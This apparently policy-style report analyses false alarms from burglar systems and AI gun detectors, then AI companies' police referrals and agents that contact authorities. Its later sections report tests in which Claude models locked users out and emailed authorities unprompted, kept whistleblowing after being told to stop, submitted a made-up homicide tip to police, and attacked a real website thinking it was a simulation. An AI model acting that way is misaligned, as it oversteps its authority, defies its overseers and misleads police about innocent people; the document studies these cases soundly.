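|---|---|---|---|
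| 2017 | 9,802 | $209,920 | Fines on companies began late in the year |
| 2018 | 6,955 | $636,385 | Higher fines, stricter checks on phone verification |
| 2019 | 3,544 | $418,341 | Verified response began in June |
| 2020 | 1,248 | $115,800 | First full year of verified response |

The 29 percent fall in 2018 is the closest available measure of what the company fines achieved, but it is uncertain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the city also revoked the registration of 39 companies that had not paid, and some of the fall may be calls that their customers would otherwise have generated. The larger falls came with verified response, and in 2020 the pandemic may also have contributed.

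Two alarm companies and their trade association sued, arguing that the Constitution barred the city from punishing companies for their customers' mistakes. In July 2020 the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the city. It reasoned that a company can train its customers, drop those who keep causing false alarms, or pass the fines on to them, and that billing a few companies is simpler than billing thousands of owners. The court refused to consider the companies' challenge to the appeals procedure because they had never used it. It did not decide whether the fines worked, because courts uphold a law of this kind if legislators could have had any conceivable rational basis for it.

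The industry then won in the state legislature. John Loud, an alarm company president, compared the fines to sending a driver's speeding ticket to Ford. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 465* (2021) lets a local government fine an alarm company only if the company made an error, installed the system badly or cannot show that it tried to verify the alarm by phone or other means. Otherwise the local government may charge the user. Governor Brian Kemp signed the bill on May 3, 2021, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Gov. Brian Kemp Signs Georgia False Alarm Law* (2021). Security Systems News' *Georgia bans false alarm fines on alarm companies* lists similar laws in California, Florida, New Jersey, Texas, Tennessee and Iowa.

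The City of Sandy Springs' *Alarm Ordinance* still tells residents that false alarm fines go to companies, not users, but state law now permits this only in those limited cases. House Bill 465 restricts fines, not dispatch policy, so the city can still refuse to send police to an unverified burglar alarm. Most of the reduction came after the city adopted that rule, so the law may have restricted the less useful of its two tools.

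### Whether a few sites cause most of the trouble

The industry would rather cities penalize the worst users. In the Sandy Springs case, the companies claimed that 20 percent of users cause 80 percent of false alarms. The Security Industry Alarm Coalition (SIAC) often says that about 85 percent of systems cause no police call in a given year. SIAC's *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Model Alarm Ordinance* (2022) reports that the share is often more than 90 percent in well-run programs. The coalition's model ordinance fines users, and SIAC credits it with an average reduction of 60 percent. If the industry is right about the cause, penalizing the worst users is fair to careful owners and efficient, because a city can concentrate on a few addresses.

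The 85 percent figure is close to what chance alone would produce, so it does not show that a few sites are to blame. If every owner in Seattle were equally careless and false calls came at random, at the city's average of 0.19 per site per year, about 83 percent of sites would have none in a given year. The other 17 percent would look like the problem sites, but the next year's group would be mostly different sites.

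The claim about 20 percent of users is better evidence, if it is true. Sandy Springs had between 10,000 and 11,000 alarm systems and 9,292 false police calls in 2016. Chance alone would give the unluckiest 20 percent of sites about 54 percent of those calls, so a share of 80 percent would mean that some sites are much worse than others. A city can check by following the same addresses for several years. Penalties on repeat offenders make sense if the sites with three false alarms this year average two or three next year, but not if they average 0.2, because the city would then be punishing bad luck.

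### Withdrawing the response

Police can also stop responding to a site's alarms, as they did in Los Angeles after a site's second false alarm in a year. Alarm calls in the city fell by about half, but the city raised its fines at the same time, so the effect of suspending responses alone is unknown.

British police have a national rule that they stop responding to an intruder alarm after three false calls in any 12 months. Devon & Cornwall Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request ref* (2024) quotes the text, which requires police to give at least 14 days' notice and the company that maintains the alarm to tell the monitoring center to stop passing on its activations. The limit for hold-up alarms in that text is two, although guidance from the NSI, an inspectorate for security companies, gives three. Police restore the response once someone has found and fixed the cause of the false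 alarms. NSI's *Release of 2025 NPCC Security Systems Policy* (2025) says the current requirements apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and now put more weight on certificates showing that a system meets the standard. Police chiefs revised the requirements again in February 2026. Scotland has its own policy.

A limit of three false calls a year separates good sites from bad ones fairly well. A site with Seattle's average rate has about a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the limit in a given year, while a site that averages three false calls a year has a 58 percent chance. Withdrawing police response also requires no collection agency, and the owner can restore it by repairing the system. But a real burglary during the suspension may get no police response. That risk may be tolerable for an empty warehouse, but it would be reckless for gun alerts from a school, where a better penalty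 is to suspend automatic action and keep human review.

Britain also puts pressure on alarm companies. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an inspectorate monitors their false alarm rates, and if a company won't reduce a high rate, police ignore its alarms unless there is evidence of a crime in progress. American police could publish each company's rate for buyers to compare, though this takes a lot of staff time. False calls per customer would be a better measure than the share of calls that are false, because that share depends on how much burglary there is near a company's customers. But a company can lower either figure by reporting fewer alarms.

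### Who can prevent an AI detector's errors

Most false burglar alarms begin with a mistake by the owner or an employee, which gives the industry a reason to say that users should pay. A gun detector has no comparable user. A student whose bag of chips is mistaken for a gun has done nothing wrong, and fines or training would not change how the next student holds a bag. Only the people who built, installed or operated the system, or who reviewed or responded to its alerts, could have prevented the error.

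The developer trains the model, sets its default threshold and designs the alert. It also sees errors from every customer, and Matthews reports that Omnilert says its customers include more than 600 schools. The installer controls camera angles and lighting, which can make a gun impossible to recognise however good the model is. A school district decides who gets alerts and what they may do with them. Reviewers can reject a false flag, and police can check the flag's status and choose how to approach.

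At Kenwood High School, police handcuffed four students after staff had cancelled an alert. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the alert resulted from a student's hand movements together with the position and reflective surface of an object. Some mistakes of this kind will always get through, and two other fixes may have been easier than training a better model. The developer could have shown "cancelled" across the image, or the police could have had a dispatcher check the alert's status.

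The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With an AI detector, who that is depends on the harm. A contract could make the vendor pay for false alerts that its reviewers forward, and make the district responsible if its staff act on a cancelled alert. The police would be responsible for how officers treat people at the scene. If police fined the school for each false alert, as they fine a shop, the money would move from one public budget to another, and the vendor would have no more reason to improve.

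### A charge for both errors

If alarm companies are fined for false alarms but not for missed events, they can avoid every fine by never reporting anything. Joseph Gullett, the legislator who introduced Georgia's bill, said a business owner in Sandy Springs had complained to him that an alarm company would not call the police for fear of a fine. That is one politician's account, but it is what the fines would lead a company to do.

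In this example, which uses invented figures, a vendor's gun-detection software raises 20 strong flags in a year, 4 of which show real guns. It also raises 100 medium flags, 4 of which show real guns, and 2,000 weak flags, 2 of which do. The vendor decides which of the three groups to send to the police. A false alert does $2,000 of harm on average, and a missed gun loses a response worth $98,000. The last two columns show what the vendor would owe if the contract charged only for false alerts, and if it charged for both errors at their full cost.

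| Flags sent to police | False alerts | Guns missed | Owed, false alerts only | Owed, both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | $0 | $980,000 |
| Strong | 16 | 6 | $32,000 | $620,000 |
| Strong and medium | 112 | 2 | $224,000 | $420,000 |
| All | 2,110 | 0 | $4,220,000 | $4,220,000 |

Under the first contract, the vendor does best by sending no flags. Under the second, it does best by sending the strong and medium flags, which is also best for the public. The threshold rule gives the same answer. With L at $2,000 and G at $98,000, police should respond when the chance of a gun is at least 2 percent. Medium flags are above that threshold, since they are real 4 percent of the time, and weak flags are below it, at 0.1 percent. If the charge for a missed gun were only $10,000, the vendor would send just the strong flags, and police would miss six guns a year instead of two.

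Missed guns are hard to find. If only half are ever discovered, the charge for each one discovered has to double to keep the same incentive. A district could avoid this problem by paying the vendor a bonus for each real gun it reports instead of charging a penalty for each one it misses. With a bonus of $98,000 and the same $2,000 charge, the vendor would again do best by sending the strong and medium flags, and would earn $784,000 − $224,000, or $560,000. Baltimore County happens to allocate $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, regardless of whether its alerts are correct. The bonus would give the vendor a reason to have doubtful alerts counted as real, so someone independent would have to record the outcomes.

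Most districts would see far fewer than ten guns a year, so the vendor's income would depend largely on luck. Staged tests can spread the charge more evenly. If the district runs 200 tests a year, charging $4,900 for each missed replica gives the vendor the same incentive as charging $98,000 for each missed gun in a year with ten real guns. This works only if the replicas are about as hard to spot as real guns and the vendor can't tell when a test is under way.

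### Two lawsuits over opposite errors

American courts may soon set damages for both false alarms and missed events, because two groups of plaintiffs are suing Omnilert. No court has ruled in either case on whether the company is liable.

The four Kenwood students filed *Allen v. Omnilert* in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on November 17, 2026. Their lawyers describe the case in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. The students allege that Omnilert was negligent, that school officials had no adequate procedures to stop an armed response to a false alert, and that police stopped and searched them unlawfully. They want compensatory and punitive damages, and an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until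 adequate verification, cancellation and training procedures are in place.

The inspector general found that staff cancelled the alert and that the alert's design made the cancellation easy to overlook. The complaint goes further than these findings. The students allege that more than 99 percent of alerts in the county's schools were false positives, but the inspector general counted alerts that did not require a call to police, including some that showed replica weapons. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) also says that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review. The school district and the police have defended the initial review but acknowledged problems with what happened after the cancellation.

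In the other case, the software missed a gun. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounding others before killing himself. Omnilert's system was running but sent no alert before the shooting began. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) describes the suit that a survivor, Antonyous Henin, filed on May 1, 2026. He alleges that Omnilert's product was defective, that the company failed to warn schools of the product's limits, and that its advertising was misleading. He also alleges that the installer, System Integrations, negligently positioned and configured the cameras. Omnilert says the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading.

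That explanation may help Omnilert against the claim of a defective design, but it makes the claim about warnings more important. A school that knew how close a gun had to be could have moved its cameras or bought something else. Henin's lawyers also note that Omnilert removed references to reliability from its website after the shooting. A jury may never hear this, because courts generally don't allow later improvements as proof of fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Henin may also have to show that an alert would have come early enough to make a difference.

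A lower threshold might have helped at Antioch, but it would produce more false alerts like the one at Kenwood. If damages for a death are far larger than damages for a wrongful search, vendors will have a reason to send more alerts. Other remedies would reduce one error without making the other more common. Better camera placement would reduce missed guns, and clearer cancellations would prevent needless armed responses.

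### What vendors may promise

A regulator can act on a vendor's claims without waiting for an injury. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Evolv Technologies, whose AI-assisted scanners check people for weapons at the doors of schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misled customers about how well the scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items. At one school, according to the FTC, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the "false alarm rate" reached 50 percent. (The phrase leaves it unclear whether that was half of the people scanned or half of the alarms.)

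Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims about its scanners' accuracy and required it to let some school customers cancel their contracts. Evolv did not have to pay a fine, and no court decided how accurate the scanners were. The case gives vendors a reason to test before they advertise, but it does not set a minimum standard, so a company could sell a detector whose alarms are 99 percent false as long as it told buyers.

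### When an alert justifies a stop

American police may briefly stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest the person is involved in a crime. Courts have never defined this standard as a percentage, and no appeals court seems to have ruled on a stop based on an AI gun alert. Rulings on other detectors suggest how courts might approach such a stop.

The closest case is *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2014. A license plate reader misread one digit and matched Denise Green's car to a stolen vehicle. Officers pointed guns at her, made her kneel and handcuffed her. The officer who stopped her said he assumed a colleague had confirmed the match, but nobody had compared the full plate with the alert. The court held that a jury could find the stop unlawful. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), the Seventh Circuit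 upheld a stop that followed a ShotSpotter alert, but police had also received 911 calls, and the car was the only one they saw leaving the area late at night. The court did not decide whether the alert alone would have been enough.

These rulings treat an alert as one piece of evidence that officers should check if they can. That could matter at Kenwood, where the police department's own representative had helped cancel the alert. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), officers may rely on another department's bulletin only if whoever issued it had reasonable suspicion. The students' lawyers also argue that police need a reason to suspect each person they stop, and that standing beside someone in an alert is not enough. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, took a similar view in *United States v. Curry* (2020). It ruled against officers who had no particular reason to suspect the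 man they stopped, who was one of several people near the sound of gunshots.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) fits badly with what is known about base rates. The court held that a drug-sniffing dog's good results in controlled tests can justify trusting its alert enough to search a car. It gave less weight to the dog's record in the field, because a dog that seems wrong may have smelled drugs that were no longer there. That is a fair point about field records, but a controlled test measures the hit rate and the false positive rate, not precision. Police usually bring a dog to a car after something has made them suspicious, whereas a camera scans everyone who walks past, so a gun detector could pass the same kind of test and still be wrong nearly every time it sends an alert. A judge who applied *Harris* to such a system would need to ask how common guns are where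 it operates.

### European duties and liability

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand each system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

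The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. Gun-detection software that sends police by itself would probably qualify, but software that only alerts a school guard might not. A vendor could therefore have fewer duties if a guard decides whether to call the police, even if the guard confirms every alert without looking.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. When a product is meant to prevent harm, courts must also consider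 any failure to do so, which could help someone shot with a gun that a detector missed.

The directive gives less help to people harmed by false alarms. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. If police handcuff a student at gunpoint, the student could claim for diagnosed trauma but not for fright or humiliation alone. A city could not use the directive to recover the cost of its officers' time.

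## AI agents that report danger or call for help

Burglar alarms and gun detectors each watch for one kind of event, defined in advance. Chatbots and AI agents come across many kinds of danger while doing other work. A user may describe a plan to kill someone, or an elderly resident may stop answering questions. An AI system can then trigger an emergency response in three ways.

| Arrangement | State in late 2026 | Who decides to call for help |
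|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags conversations for company staff | OpenAI and Anthropic both do this | Staff |
| An agent can send messages, place calls or operate locks and machines | Agents already use email and web forms, but the known reports to authorities come from tests | The agent, unless its operator requires approval |
| An agent reviews another detector's alarms | Exists in part, since OpenAI uses reasoning models alongside simpler classifiers | Staff or the agent, depending on the design |

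Some machines that an AI agent might one day control are already on sale. *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* (Von Quednow, 2026) describes drones that can break through windows and help clear classrooms. They are launched remotely, and no school seems to let an AI agent launch them.

### Police referrals by AI companies

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides which ChatGPT users to report to police. Automated systems flag accounts and conversations. Trained staff then review each one in context and may dismiss it, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation. The company notifies police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time.

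OpenAI's response is graded, since most cases end in something milder than a referral to law enforcement. On October 30, 2026, the company added two steps. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

OpenAI announced that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how many there had been in earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but it hasn't committed to publishing any of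 those counts. It does publish exact counts in other categories, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026.

To estimate precision and the hit rate, an outsider would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many referrals were well founded, and how many unreported users went on to hurt someone. OpenAI has published none of these figures. Anthropic, which makes Claude, doesn't seem to have published even its total number of referrals.

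*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the two Anthropic referrals that are public. In one, a user claimed on a Friday afternoon in August to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target. The company told San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. The gap of more than three days is hard to reconcile with an imminent threat, although staff may not have seen the message until Tuesday.

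The second user, a woman in Florida, wrote early one Saturday that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and deputies arrested her at home. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff says she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting users and has not said who decides or how quickly, but does not argue that it should have kept quiet in either case.

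### Whether a referral was right

OpenAI's clearest known success was also in Florida. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing USA Today, says that police visited the woman and learned that he had been harassing her by phone, text and social media. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. He had claimed to own several guns, but his lawyer said he had none, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

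A case in Brazil is less clear. Rijo reports that police held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on chats in which he allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police. The farmer denies guilt and is now free with an electronic tag. His lawyer complains that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. An officer in the Florida stalking case said that file also contained only the user's messages. Companies should send both sides of the conversation, because the replies could show that a user had asked for a story or that the chatbot had encouraged him.

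The share of referrals in which police find evidence outside the chat, such as a weapon, a journey to the victim's home or, as in Florida, a phone full of threatening messages, is a more useful measure of accuracy than the share that lead to an arrest or are followed by violence. An arrest doesn't prove that a referral was right, because a written threat can be a crime even if the writer never meant to carry it out. If police visit someone who then does nothing, they may have prevented a murder, or there may never have been a plan.

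### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and a teacher at a school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that software had flagged the account to staff, who reviewed it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before referring an account to police. The killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

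OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Victims and their families have sued, alleging that OpenAI's own investigators considered the threat credible and recommended calling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. The province has also sued (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). If the plaintiffs are right, the classifier and the reviewers both identified the threat, and the failure was in who had the authority to decide whether to report it.

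According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account today. That is probably an improvement, but one missed case, however terrible, isn't enough evidence to decide how far to lower the threshold. The number of false alarms depends on how many harmless accounts look like that one. OpenAI could find out by applying its new criteria to every account it banned for violence in June 2025, then counting how many it would now report and how many of those users are known to have hurt anyone.

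### An illustration with 1.2 billion users

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that 120 of them, or one in 10 million, are planning serious violence. Suppose also that a classifier flags 99 percent of those 120 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. These rates are invented, and the classifier is probably better than any real one.

The classifier flags 119 people who are planning violence and about 120,000 who aren't, so roughly one flag in 1,000 is true. For half the flags to be true, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one user in 10 million. The base rate is a guess, but even with 1,200 planners instead of 120, only about one flag in 100 would be true.

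OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter come to about 15 a week. If its classifier performed like this one, staff would be referring one in every 8,000 flagged users. Even if all 15 were real planners, they might be only one in eight of those active that week. The share of planners who are eventually referred could be much higher, because someone who plans for two months appears in eight or nine weekly totals but needs only one referral. The published figure is therefore consistent with OpenAI catching nearly all planners or missing most of them.

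Reviewing 120,000 flags a week at five minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about 250 full-time staff. If the staff recognised 90 percent of the real planners and wrongly reported one in 1,000 of the others, police would get 107 true referrals and 120 false ones a week. A precision of 47 percent would be remarkable for events this rare, but each year police would still make more than 6,000 needless inquiries, and staff would read more than six million innocent conversations, including some of the most private things users had ever written.

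An AI agent could do the first round of reading. If it passed on 95 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the false ones, staff would have about 113 real cases and 1,200 false ones to read each week, which is work for three people instead of 250. The agent would miss six real cases a week. As with any second check, the 1 percent rate has to hold for conversations that the classifier has already wrongly flagged. A user who knows that a model will read the chat can also disguise a real plan, for example as the plot of a novel.

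### Agents that contact the authorities themselves

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests, describes tests in which the model worked as an agent inside a fictional organisation, found evidence of serious wrongdoing, and had tools such as email. If its instructions also told it to take initiative or act boldly, it frequently locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one example it reported apparently falsified drug-trial data to the US Food and Drug Administration without being asked to. Anthropic warned that this behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

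Later tests suggest that an agent's instructions and tools strongly affect whether it reports misconduct. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues tested models from several developers in staged cases of misconduct. The models differed widely in how often they told outsiders. They reported more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when given a more detailed workflow or more tools for dealing with the problem in other ways. An operator can therefore make an agent more or less likely to call the police by changing a few lines of text, perhaps without meaning to.

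The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a test in which Claude learned that Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated chief executive rejected the concern and told Claude to stop, but Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. Anthropic ran simulations on models from six developers in the summer of 2026, and calls the results a snapshot of what turns up when researchers actively look for such failures. Like tests of a gun detector on a set full of guns, these scenarios show what a model can do but not how often it would do it in ordinary use.

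Current policies discourage agents from reporting on their own initiative. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to more or less rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now, because its judgement isn't yet good enough and mistakes could do great harm. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, forbids models from appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality. Neither rule stops an operator from authorizing an agent to call an ambulance.

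An agent has already sent police a false report by accident. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the text the model submitted, in which it claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content, not trying to mislead anyone.

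The harm was small because police software marked the Anthropic model's false homicide tip as spam. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) reports that the tip never reached the center that would have investigated it. But Anthropic took ten weeks to discover the tip, and by then a more convincing one could have led police to an innocent person. The company had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not thought to forbid it to submit forms. Listing the actions an agent is allowed to take is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee every way an agent might contact the police.

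### Whether an agent should act when nobody answers

The case for letting an agent act is strongest when someone may die within minutes and everyone the agent tries to contact is asleep or out of reach. If it must wait for approval, it can't call for help, however likely the danger is. People already accept automatic calls from simpler devices such as the Apple Watch, which can call emergency services when its wearer falls hard and then doesn't move for about a minute. An agent could do better because it can ask the person what happened, answer the dispatcher's questions and call back to cancel.

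Critics can object that such agents might run in millions of homes and on millions of phones, so an error rate that looks negligible in one home could overwhelm a dispatch center. People who had no say in the agents' use would then wait longer for an ambulance. Someone could also use an agent to send police to frighten an enemy. People who know that a machine may report them might stop confiding in it, including some whom it could have persuaded to get help.

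These objections apply much more strongly to some calls than others. A needless ambulance wastes a crew's time, while armed officers who expect a killer may shoot someone. A collapse is also easier to define and test for than "danger". It seems reasonable to let an agent call an ambulance for a short list of medical emergencies, after checks with measured error rates, but not to let it send police whenever it finds something alarming, at least until someone knows how often it would be wrong.

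### How far burglar alarms are a guide

AI agents have the same base-rate problem as burglar alarms. The best reason to expect better results from agents is that they can look for more evidence. An employee and a burglar both trigger a door contact, but an agent could ask who is there, check the staff calendar and phone the manager within a minute. If these checks are reliable, they could do the work of Salt Lake City's guards at almost no cost.

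An alarm company can count burglaries, but nobody can measure an agent's hit rate for events that nobody has listed. An agent told to call for help when something is wrong is in effect running many detectors at once, and each one adds false alarms. Suppose an agent watches for 50 kinds of danger and wrongly detects each one on one day in 10,000. A home would have almost two false alarms a year on average, compared with one every 27 years if the agent watched for only one kind.

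Someone may stage evidence for an AI agent because they want to trigger a response. People already make false reports to human call-takers, often to send armed police to an enemy's home, which is known as swatting. Nova Scotia RCMP's *Search efforts by RCMP and partner agencies* (2026) describes a milder case, in which someone texted a helpline to say they needed medical help on a trail. The helpline told the police, and police, firefighters, paramedics and park staff searched for hours with off-road vehicles and a drone. They found nobody, and police now believe the texts were a hoax.

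The helpline had no evidence beyond the texts, but its call turned an anonymous message into a report from a known organisation. An agent that passes on a message would do the same. So would an AI company that reported a murder plan typed by somebody who had logged in to a victim's account. The agent or company should tell police what it observed itself and what it only received, and check the message through a channel the sender doesn't control, such as a phone number already on file.

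False information can also lead a model to treat a real situation as a simulation or drill. In several of Anthropic's security tests, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Similarly, a home-care agent could ignore a person's collapse if false information led it to treat the collapse as a drill.

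The four runs also illustrate a danger of using many copies of one model. Copies of an agent share their training, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead others. By contrast, an employee who forgets the alarm code at one shop doesn't affect the shop next door. In the winter of 2022–23, iPhones with a new crash-detection feature made many automatic calls to dispatchers near American ski resorts about skiers who were fine. If 100,000 homes run the same agent and 2 percent of the copies mistake a death scene in a popular television drama for a real one, dispatchers will get 2,000 calls in one evening.

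An operator can limit this by sending each update to a few hundred homes first and capping how many calls the whole fleet may place in an hour. But an earthquake or a heat wave would also produce a burst of real calls, so calls above the cap should go to human staff, not be dropped.

### A home-care agent and a possible collapse

In this hypothetical example, an AI agent is installed in the home of an 82-year-old woman who lives alone and has agreed to have it. It has a camera, a motion sensor, a speaker, a phone line and control of the front door lock. Its task is to detect when she is on the floor and can't get up. All the figures here are invented.

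Suppose a resident collapses once every two years in such homes, so 100 homes would have 50 collapses a year. The camera software flags 95 percent of real collapses and raises one false flag per home every ten days, when the resident stretches on a mat or drops a coat. After a flag, the agent asks aloud whether she is all right. If she is fine, she says so within 20 seconds 95 percent of the time. If she has collapsed, she gives no reassuring answer 98 percent of the time. The agent then checks the motion sensor for normal movement elsewhere in the home. This check lets through 95 percent of the remaining real cases and 20 percent of the false ones.

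| Stage | Real, per year | False, per year | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera flag | 48 | 3,650 | 1.3% |
| No reassuring answer | 47 | 183 | 20% |
| Motion sensor agrees | 44 | 37 | 55% |

If a needless ambulance does $1,000 of harm and a needed one does $50,000 of good, the agent should call when the chance of a collapse is at least 2 percent. A camera flag alone doesn't reach that threshold, so the agent has to ask the question first. If no one answers, the chance is high enough to justify an ambulance. The agent should still check the motion sensor, because normal movement lowers the chance to about 1.6 percent, just below the threshold. The check takes a few seconds and prevents 146 needless calls a year in the 100 homes, but it also causes about two needed calls to be missed or delayed.

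**When nobody answers.** If the motion sensor agrees with the camera, the agent calls an ambulance and phones the woman's daughter at the same time. It doesn't wait for the daughter to answer, because 55 percent is far above the threshold, but it cancels the ambulance if she says her mother is sitting next to her. If the motion sensor is broken, the chance is still 20 percent, so the agent calls an ambulance. If the sensor contradicts the camera, the agent repeats the question and tries the daughter, then a neighbour. After five minutes of silence it calls an ambulance, because the woman would probably have answered by then if she were just in the next room.

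The agent may call only the ambulance service, the daughter, the neighbour and the care company's staff. It tells the dispatcher that it is an automated system and that no person has confirmed the collapse, and it describes what the camera and motion sensor show. It unlocks the front door only after the dispatcher confirms that the crew has arrived. Otherwise a burglar could get the door opened by faking a collapse or shouting convincingly through the letterbox.

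For each flag, the company logs the software version, the images, the question and the reply, every call and its time, and what the ambulance crew found. It also logs collapses that the agent missed, which the daughter or a carer may discover hours later. False flags that end with "I'm fine" matter too, because each home has about 35 a year, and a woman who has to answer one every ten days may eventually unplug the machine.

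**Responsible party.** An agent can't pay damages, and BNN Bloomberg notes that Pennsylvania's law against false reports applies to "a person". The contract should name who is responsible for each kind of failure. The care company is responsible for missed collapses and needless calls, because it chose the model and set the threshold. If it bought the agent from a developer and an update caused the error, it can recover its losses from the developer. The daughter's only duty is to keep her phone number current. A named manager at the care company may switch off automatic calls and, if so, must have staff ready to take over. About 100 needless ambulance calls a day are forecast across 100,000 homes. If an update broke the motion check so that it always agreed with the camera, there would be 500, and the manager should notice on the first day.
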